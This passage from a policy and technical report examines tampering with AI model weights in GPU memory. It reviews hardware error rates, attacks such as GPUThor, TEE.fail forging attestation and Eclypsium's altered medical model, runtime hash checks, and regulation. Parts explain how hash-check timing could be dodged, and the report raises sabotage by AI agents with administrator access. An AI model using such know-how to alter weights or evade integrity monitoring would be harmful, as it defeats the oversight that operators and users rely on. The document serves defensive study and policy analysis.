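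*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta, for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM3 memory was the top cause of interruptions, with 155, or 22.9% of the total. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, memory caused about one interruption per 365,000 GPU-hours, slightly less often than in 2024. Memory therefore seems to have become the top cause because Meta had reduced other faults.

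Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, compared two generations of GPU on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours on average, compared with every 283,271 hours for an A100. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory, 96 GB instead of 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24% shorter on the H100. The comparison is based on only 24 errors on the H100s and 34 on the A100s.

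*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,693 GPUs in the Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter supercomputers. Delta and Perlmutter together logged about 7.2 million corrected errors, all on fewer than 5% of their GPUs. On one day in August 2023, Perlmutter logged 1.4 million, a fifth of its total.

The paper reports that the rates of uncorrected errors on Delta and Polaris differed by a factor of more than 2,500. Much of that gap comes from repeated errors, since Polaris logged 39,837 errors in 44 separate events. Counting events instead of errors reduces the difference to a factor of 11.

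| Record | GPU | GPU-hours per uncorrectable memory event |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, with the count from Ko and colleagues | H100 | about 295,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | GPUs with HBM3 | about 365,000 |
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | H100 | 88,768 |
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | A100 | 283,271 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Polaris | A100 | about 333,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Perlmutter | A100 | about 595,000 |
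| Zhu and colleagues, Delta | A100 and A40 | about 3.7 million, from two events |

The rows measure slightly different things. Meta's rows count interrupted jobs, and Zhu and colleagues count increases in a GPU's error counter. Cui and colleagues also include pairs of corrected errors at the same memory location, because NVIDIA's driver treats these as uncorrectable. Such pairs make up 33 of the 34 A100 errors, which helps explain why the two studies of Delta disagree.

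If we leave out the row with only two events, a GPU in constant use would have an uncorrectable error about once every 10 to 70 years, and a fleet of 10,000 such GPUs would have one about every 9 to 60 hours.

Other manufacturers' chips have similar problems. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of failed training jobs on Meta's AMD MI350X chips more than halved from its peak as Meta dealt with faults including HBM errors and silent data corruption. Ko and colleagues report that HBM2 memory in Huawei's data centres averaged 35 errors per device per month over two years.

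### Telling an attack from a failing card

With ECC on, the *GPUThor* attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. An operator who tracks these errors should easily notice a card that has them hourly instead of once a decade. But they would probably conclude the card was broken, because failing memory produces many of the same signs.

Natural errors also come in bursts. In one episode, Delta recorded about 300 corrected errors a minute for eight hours. Natural errors can cluster in neighbouring rows too, as Rowhammer flips do. In *Cordial*, Gu, Gu and colleagues examined more than 10,000 Huawei AI processors and found that 78% of the memory banks with serious errors had them in clusters of nearby rows. About 96% of the affected rows failed without earlier warning, so a sudden failure isn't suspicious in itself.

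Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between memory errors and temperature, power use or workload. Most of the affected GPUs on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks, so errors that start and stop are normal.

Errors that follow a customer's program from one card to another would be a better clue, because a hardware fault is much less likely to explain failures on both cards. Checking for this pattern requires matching error logs with job records, which Zhu and colleagues could not do because the job records were private.

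### Silent data corruption

Counters miss silent errors by definition, so estimates of their frequency depend on how thoroughly a company looks for them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, attribute about 1.4% of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption on GPUs, which would be six cases. They also cite a report from Google of one such event every week or two in its clusters of TPUs, the AI chips it designs.

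In Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions in the category of numerical problems and silent corruption to seven machines. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training.

These counts work out to one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours in the Llama 3 job, 1.5 million in Meta's later job (again assuming eight GPUs per server), and 1.9 million at ByteDance. At these rates, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident every 6 to 15 days. The count for Meta's later job may include problems with other causes, so its true rate could be lower.

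ByteDance's detection system, Aegis, makes use of work that training repeats anyway. To save memory, training software often discards an intermediate result and computes it again later. Aegis keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second, which should be identical to the last bit. For matrix multiplication it uses a checksum. If C = AB, then

$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

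where **1** is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the result, and the right side reaches the same totals by a much cheaper route. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so Aegis repeats a suspicious calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86%.

Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Lei and colleagues also ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines known to be faulty, and the tests identified two. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service. Testing new cards would miss many faults anyway, because 40% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared about a year after deployment.

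### Which errors change the weights

Most silent errors occur in the circuits that do the arithmetic. The GPU computes a wrong answer from correct weights, so a hash of the weights would still match. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found no relationship between ECC error counts and silent corruption. They write that memory protected by ECC was not the source of the corruption.

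Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, report an exception. On one of their eight faulty machines, a GPU stored a number in HBM and later read it back with one bit changed, and ECC did not flag the error. The number was an intermediate result, but weights are stored in the same memory with the same protection. Silent changes in HBM therefore seem to be rare but possible. Lei and colleagues do not explain how the error got past ECC.

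During a training run at Meta, 32 consecutive weights in one layer of a model with 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers identified the machine that held that part of the model and used diagnostic tools to confirm that it was faulty. Salpekar and colleagues don't say whether the error began in memory or in arithmetic.

Meta took from several hours to several days to find the cause of such errors. Engineers at ByteDance usually suspected their own software first and could spend weeks on it before considering the hardware. Engineers would probably consider tampering even later, if at all. Meta's table of causes has no category for tampering, although it lists seven interruptions with unknown causes.

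Aegis also caught a bug in ByteDance's training software that made a program write outside its own area of memory. Aegis detected it because the recomputed result no longer matched. A check designed for accidents can therefore catch other changes too, provided it compares the data with something independent.

### How often accidents would trigger a hash check

Hash checks are more useful in serving than in training because the weights normally stay fixed between updates, so any difference from the reference hash means that something is wrong. But serving has no equivalent of the training loss, the running measure of error that often reveals a problem. NVIDIA's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training* calls the effect of silent errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

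ByteDance's figures can be used to estimate roughly how often a runtime hash would raise a false alarm. Lei and colleagues describe one memory fault that ECC missed in about 35 million GPU-hours. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would accumulate that many hours in about two weeks. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be less than one false alarm a day across the fleet, so engineers could investigate each one. A single case can't support a precise rate, and Aegis doesn't check everything. Still, a hash mismatch should be much stronger evidence of tampering than a strange answer or a rising error count, which both have many ordinary causes.

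An engineer could then test whether a hardware fault had altered the weights. Every silent fault that Aegis detected could be reproduced on the same GPU, although this took anywhere from seconds to days. One GPU with a memory fault passed all its tests after a reboot and failed again a month later. If several servers had the same altered blocks of weights, a hardware fault would be very unlikely to be the cause.

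### Anthropic and Irregular's design

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*. The paper describes a reference design for running a model so that the company hosting it cannot see the weights. The design can optionally hide users' data from the host as well.

The model's owner encrypts the weights. A loader program inside a TEE must present an acceptable attestation report to get the decryption key, much as in NVIDIA's key-release process. The loader then decrypts the weights and runs the model.

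The design requires the loader to be generic, so the same program can run many different models. Its attestation report therefore identifies the loader but not the weights. Tinfoil's Modelwrap, by contrast, puts a hash of the weights in its report.

The design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic is mainly meant to prevent theft. It refers to the two highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting model weights, which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities. The paper says confidential computing addresses "threats to the integrity of the code and confidentiality of the data". That description leaves out the integrity of the data, which is what altering weights threatens. The design keeps the host's operating system away from the decrypted weights, so it should also block some tampering, but the paper does not list this as a separate goal.

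Its advice on building the loader is more directly useful. The model's owner and the hosting company should both be able to read the source code, partly so that the owner can confirm that the loader does not manipulate the weights. One party builds the loader, and the others rebuild it and check that the files are identical. The loader should also include as little outside code as possible. These steps would make it harder to slip in a malicious library before launch.

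The paper also warns that an attacker can run an old version of the loader and exploit a known flaw in it if that version can still obtain the decryption key. The owner therefore has to withdraw the old version's access to the key.

The design does not recheck the weights after loading, and the paper does not say that Anthropic serves Claude this way. Irregular called the work "a critical step toward a future" in which companies can deploy powerful models with cryptographic guarantees, which describes a plan. Anthropic may have changed its systems since June 2025.

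### What other companies have disclosed

According to the paper, confidential-computing products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide some of the guarantees the design needs. The paper also cites two example projects, one on Amazon's cloud and one on NVIDIA's H100. Both protect users' data, which is separate from protecting the integrity of the weights.

Meta and ByteDance have published methods that come closer to checking weights in memory. Meta runs the same short training job on different servers, using settings that should make every calculation repeatable, and compares the saved model states. A server whose result differs is probably faulty. When ByteDance suspects silent corruption, it runs two copies of the training job on identical data and compares hashes of the values passed between stages of the model. The hashing makes the job about 3% slower.

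Both companies can therefore compare large amounts of model data bit by bit with acceptable overhead. They use these methods to find faulty hardware during training. Neither they nor Anthropic describes hashing the weights again while a model is serving users. This is consistent with the view of Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara that monitoring after loading is usually absent or limited.

A company cannot show that it checks the weights in use just by disclosing that it uses attestation. Customers would also need to know whether it hashes the copy in GPU memory, how often it does so, and who controls the reference value.

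### What a lack of reported cases would mean

The error records described here contain no confirmed tampering, but they would be unlikely to show it because they are meant to sort hardware and software faults. The Eclypsium work was a demonstration. The malicious Python packages that reached AI servers in 2026 stole credentials and did not edit weights.

How much a lack of reports would prove depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed tampering and made it public. Let p be the probability, before looking for reports, that tampering has happened, and let d be the chance that it would then have become public. If no reports exist, the probability becomes

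$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the probability that someone has altered model weights in a working system's memory is 10%. If such tampering had only a 5% chance of being detected and publicly reported, a lack of reports lowers the probability to about 9.5%. If that chance were 80%, the probability falls to about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but the chance of detection and public reporting is probably low today, because few operators have published a check that would detect altered weights in memory, restarting a server can erase the evidence, and a company that found tampering might keep it private.

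A lack of reports is not a sign of hidden attacks either, since the formula never gives a result above p. It would be much better evidence of safety if operators checked the weights regularly and published the results, including how many mismatches they traced to faulty hardware.

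## Rules and the argument over requiring these checks

Most official texts on AI security focus on the theft of model weights. A few also mention unauthorised changes to them, and an EU code of practice names confidential computing. None of the texts described below requires a company to recheck the weights once they are in GPU memory.

### California's SB 53

The State of California enacted *California Senate Bill 53* in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

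Whether this duty covers a model already in use depends on the word "unreleased", which the law does not define. On a narrow reading, the duty ends when the company launches the model. The law uses "release date" in that sense where it lists what a company must publish about a new model. On a broad reading, weights stay unreleased until the company lets the public download them, so the duty also covers a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers.

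The broad reading is more plausible. Legislators applied the word to the weights and had a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. The narrow reading would also end the protection against theft on launch day, when the weights are still just as valuable.

Even so, the duty is light. A company has to describe its approach and follow it, and a framework that protected only stored files would probably satisfy the text. The law becomes stricter once a company makes a promise. If its framework said it hashed the weights in GPU memory every hour but the company did not do so, it would breach both the duty to follow its framework and a ban on materially false statements about compliance.

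SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised modification of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". In Eclypsium's demonstration, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. A real case would be reportable if the patient came to harm as a result. Altering a model's estimate of the chance of war would not be reportable unless it led to death, injury or one of the catastrophes the law defines.

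The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never checks its weights may never have anything to report. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents. An empty summary would be little evidence against tampering that hurt nobody or that nobody noticed.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or triages emergency patients. Providers must make these systems resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An outsider who tampers with a system's memory fits that description well. The article lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, but does not mention memory, attestation or confidential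 computing. It is unclear whether "third parties" could include the provider's own staff.

These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. The European Commission can therefore now demand information, ask for access to a model or order a recall.

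Providers can show that they meet Article 55 by following a voluntary code, whose security chapter, as the European Commission notes, matters only to a small number of companies. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is the most specific of the official texts. To prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use, it calls for "confidential computing as appropriate", in attested trusted execution environments based on hardware. Other measures would help against tampering too:

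- Companies should decrypt weights only into non-persistent memory and only for legitimate use.
- They should authorise each person and program that needs access to the weights, and review the list at least every six months.
- They should run background checks on staff who could get read or write access.
- They should inspect data centres regularly for unauthorised people and devices, which could reveal a memory interposer.

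A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in a report to the AI Office.

The code's stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, which does not fully cover the alteration of weights. One objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use, but the only measure listed for it is checking the training data for signs of tampering. None of the security measures calls for comparing the weights in use with a reference.

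The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are public, and its protections end once a company publishes the weights. Both limits make sense for preventing theft but much less sense for preventing tampering, because people who rely on a published model still need an unaltered copy.

### NIST, the joint guidance and RAND

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use and many companies choose to. Its integrity control, SI-7, calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. An enhancement to SI-7 covers checks at startup, after certain events, or at a set frequency. This wording could easily include weights in GPU memory, but the organisation decides which information to check and how often. A separate control on memory protection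 concerns unauthorised code, so it does not cover overwritten weights.

NIST is writing guides, called overlays, that adapt the catalogue to AI. In a discussion outline for a workshop in January, NIST (2026) listed SI-7 among the controls it might include, along with SI-7(5), an automatic response to integrity violations. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job candidates. Overlays for generative AI and for AI developers are due later, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

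NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated in October 2026, lists model weights as a component that its planned guides should protect. The new title follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The page still offered only the January outline, although NIST had planned to publish the first full drafts by mid-year. The finished guides will be optional for companies, and NIST says they can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

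For automatic responses, a good guide would tell operators to save the altered weights before restarting the server, since a restart destroys the evidence.

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It advises organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of AI components using cryptographic methods, digital signatures and checksums, and to keep hashes of each release in a tamper-proof place. A runtime check would need a protected hash as its starting point, but the advice is mainly about stored components and is not binding.

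RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
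| 5 | the most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's report recommends confidential computing to protect weights in use. The report is about preventing theft and misuse, so a company could reach a high security level without showing that it would notice an altered weight.

The EU code cites RAND's report as relevant guidance. It describes outside attackers who have no existing access to the company and can spend several months and up to €1 million, which closely matches RAND's third level. Such an attacker could afford to break a confidential server, since the TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000, but would first have to get into the building. Insiders may already have that access, so the code's separate requirement to consider them is especially important here.

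### The American commitments of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a two-page voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord has four layers: the companies should run internal controls, have an internal team test those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

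The companies agreed dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee.

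Stan adds that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

The published wording is mostly about what models might do to other systems, and it does not mention weight integrity, attestation or confidential computing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Monitoring a model's behaviour might reveal a crude alteration, but probably not one like TFL's, which changed the answer to a single question.

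The companies had not published the minimum standards by early December, so the standards could still cover weights. If they don't, the outside auditors may have nothing on the subject to examine, because they assess the controls a company already has. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds run other companies' models, are not among the six signatories.

A separate American framework gives the government early access to powerful models. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration reportedly finished it in August 2026 and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers altered weights.

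| Text | Status in December 2026 | Names memory, attestation or confidential computing | What it asks about altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | in force | no | describe how the company prevents unauthorised modification |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | from December 2027 or August 2028 | no | resist outsiders who try to alter outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | in force | no | adequate security |
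| EU Code of Practice | voluntary | all three | no check of weights in use |
| NIST control SI-7 | required for federal agencies | no | detect changes to whatever the organisation lists |
| NIST overlays | early outline | no | SI-7 proposed for predictive AI |
| 2024 joint guidance | advice | hashes and signatures, mainly for stored components | confirm integrity |
| RAND levels | research report | confidential computing | mainly about theft |
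| White House accord | voluntary | no | nothing in the published wording |

### The case for requiring particular mechanisms

A strict rule might require operators of the most important models to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, run in confidential mode, and hash the weights in GPU memory at set intervals. Its main attraction is clarity, because a company either does these things or it doesn't, whereas lawyers can argue for years about what "adequate" security means. A common requirement would also prevent a careless company from undercutting a careful one, and customers who can't judge GPU security would get basic protection without having to ask for it.

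No one appears to have argued in print for a law that requires runtime checks of weights. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, comes closest. Under it, federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modelled on the rules for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The hazards it lists are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Altered weights could contribute to any of these, but the proposal does not treat them as a separate hazard.

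### The case for requiring an outcome

An outcome rule would set what a company has to achieve and leave the engineering to its staff. For example, a company might have to detect within an hour any unauthorised change to the weights in use, using a check that a single administrator cannot disable. It could do this with hashes inside a confidential VM or with a separate machine that does the checking. Engineers could adopt a better method without waiting for a regulator.

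EU legislators chose this approach in Articles 15 and 55, although the outcomes they require are much vaguer. In the US, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports something similar for AI safety in general. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI prefers New York's RAISE Act, which requires reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and enforce them. The paper does not discuss weights in memory. The one-hour rule above is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have proposed a detection time for altered weights.

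A duty to provide "adequate security" is weaker than it looks, because a company could point out that its competitors also check only files. The rule would need a numerical standard, and choosing a sensible one requires data on runtime checks in large serving fleets, which companies haven't published.

### The case for disclosure and audit

California's legislature has gone furthest with disclosure. In SB 53's findings, it says that companies' voluntary reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient, and that mandatory, standardised reporting is necessary. If the same approach were applied to weights, companies would have to state whether they check the copy in GPU memory, how often, who controls the reference values and how many mismatches they find. Regulators would then learn which checks work before requiring them.

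Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the US and abroad. As the title suggests, a company's published framework is of limited use if no one checks that the company follows it.

Auditors have pointed out that the White House accord sets few rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from competitors who do the work badly. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from accreditation rules. The argument is still sound, particularly for a subject this specialised, because an auditor who usually reviews passwords and access logs may not know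 that an attestation report leaves out the weights.

Disclosure has limits under SB 53, which lets companies redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity. A company could reasonably keep the exact timing of its hash checks secret, since an intruder who knew it could avoid detection. Companies must keep the unredacted version for five years, so a regulator or auditor might be able to see details that the public can't.

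### The case for leaving it to companies and customers

The Trump administration prefers to leave AI safety to the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, by Londono (2026) at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open.

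The British government's AI Security Institute takes a milder position, saying in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to work with industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

None of these sources discusses altered weights, but the argument applies fairly well to that problem too. An AI company loses customers if its model starts giving sabotaged answers, so it already has a reason to prevent that. Customers who want more assurance can buy it from products such as Tinfoil's Modelwrap. There is no confirmed public case of in-memory tampering in a working service. Engineers who spend months on a legal requirement also have less time for threats they see every week.

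Market pressure is weak here because customers can't punish a company for failures they don't see. If a model gives subtly bad advice on one subject, its users may never connect the advice with the company's security. The people harmed may not even be customers. Market pressure works better for outages, which are easy to notice.

### Whether tampering is likely enough to matter

Critics of requiring these checks can reasonably argue that attackers have easier options. Someone with stolen credentials could copy the weights, change the system prompt or release an altered model through the normal update process. Flipping bits on a shared GPU is slower and less likely to work.

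But an intruder with stolen administrator credentials can also overwrite weights in memory directly, and so can a dishonest employee. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against a rule aimed narrowly at Rowhammer than against a general check of the weights, which would detect a lasting change however the attacker got in. The main exception is an altered model that somebody approves as a genuine update. Requiring two people to approve each new reference hash would make that harder.

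If every company verified signatures when loading a model, attackers might find memory a more attractive target, especially if they wanted to leave no trace after a restart. The EU code adds another kind of insider by calling on companies to guard against sabotage by AI models themselves. An AI agent that manages servers could have the same access to the weights as a human administrator.

Nobody has good figures for how likely any of this is, but the cost of checking gives a sense of how likely it would have to be. Suppose a company rents 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, or about $175 million a year. By the earlier estimate, hashing 70 GB takes 0.8 seconds. A check every hour would use about 0.02% of GPU time, and one every 30 seconds would use 2.7%:

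$$\$175\text{ million} \times \frac{0.8}{3600} \approx \$39{,}000 \qquad \$175\text{ million} \times \frac{0.8}{30} \approx \$4.7\text{ million}$$

If serious tampering would do $1 billion of damage, the amount above which SB 53 can treat property damage as catastrophic, the hourly check would pay for its GPU time by lowering the yearly chance of such damage by 0.004 percentage points. The more frequent check would need to lower it by about half a percentage point. Staff time would raise both thresholds, and the hourly check would miss short-lived changes. Still, little evidence of danger is enough to justify an occasional hash. Requiring confidential computing for integrity alone would need stronger evidence, because the capacity it uses usually costs much more.

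### Whether a fixed rule outlasts the hardware

Recent attacks have weakened the case for rules that name a specific mechanism. In July 2025 a regulator could have required ECC on every GPU, following NVIDIA's advice after GPUHammer. In August 2026 the *GPUThor* paper showed that an attacker could take over a machine even with ECC on. The EU code called for attested trusted execution environments in July 2025, and about three months later the TEE.fail team had forged Intel attestation reports.

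Both measures remain useful, so neither rule would have been a mistake. The danger is that a company could do only what the rule requires. The EU code addresses this danger fairly well because it ties each measure to an objective and lets companies use a better measure instead.

SB 53 avoids the problem by naming no mechanism, but it provides few ways to make its requirements more specific later. State officials must review the law every year, but only its definitions of frontier models and developers. ARI criticises the law for lacking "updateability". An agency that could revise a technical annex every year or two would keep up with GPU security research better than a legislature would.

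A rule that requires a cryptographic hash would probably stay useful longer than one that requires a type of processor. SHA-256 has been a standard for over twenty years, and a hash can check weights in HBM, GDDR or whatever replaces them. The parts most likely to change are where the check runs and what protects it from the host.

### Who could verify compliance

Mechanisms are the easiest to verify on paper. An auditor can ask for ECC settings, and a confidential GPU server can prove its settings remotely. But the TEE.fail attack means an auditor can't rule out that the company forged that proof, so the auditor would need to visit.

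A visiting auditor could ask staff to take a server out of service, make harmless changes to a few weights without telling the monitoring team, and measure how long the alarm takes. This tests the whole system, including whether anybody responds, and doesn't require the auditor to judge the company's design.

Nor would the auditor have to test every server. If the check is switched off on a fraction f of servers, the chance of finding at least one such server among n chosen at random is

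$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of servers are unprotected, testing 59 servers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to choose which servers to test, because a company that chose them could present only protected ones.

The current rules don't require anyone to check whether model weights have been altered in memory. The EU AI Office receives a written account of a company's security measures and can ask for more. California receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments. Of the three, only the White House accord sends an outside auditor to every signatory, and its published controls do not cover the weights.

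### What smaller providers would pay

Hashing would take up no larger a share of GPU time at a small provider than at a large one. The bigger burden for a small provider is work that costs about the same at any size, such as computing reference values for each version of a model and investigating alarms. Suppose this work takes $10,000 of an engineer's time each year. A provider renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour spends about $140,000 a year on them, so the work would add 7% to that bill, compared with less than 0.01% for the company with 10,000 GPUs.

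Rules that require specific hardware could cost small providers far more. The A100 is still a capable GPU but has no full confidential mode, so a provider that owns a few would have to replace them. Such rules would also favour the few companies that make confidential GPUs and the large clouds that rent them out.

Existing rules mostly spare small companies. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. Both focus on the companies that develop the most capable models. A small firm that serves someone else's openly published model to hospitals or banks may have no duty under either to protect the weights, even though an altered answer could do real harm in those settings.

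A rule based on how people use the model would cover that firm, as Article 15 eventually will if the firm provides a high-risk system. Costs could stay low if publishers and the makers of serving engines did the shared work once. A publisher could release reference hashes for common layouts of its model along with the files, and an engine such as vLLM could include the check as a setting. Small providers would then mainly have to turn on the check and respond to its alarms.
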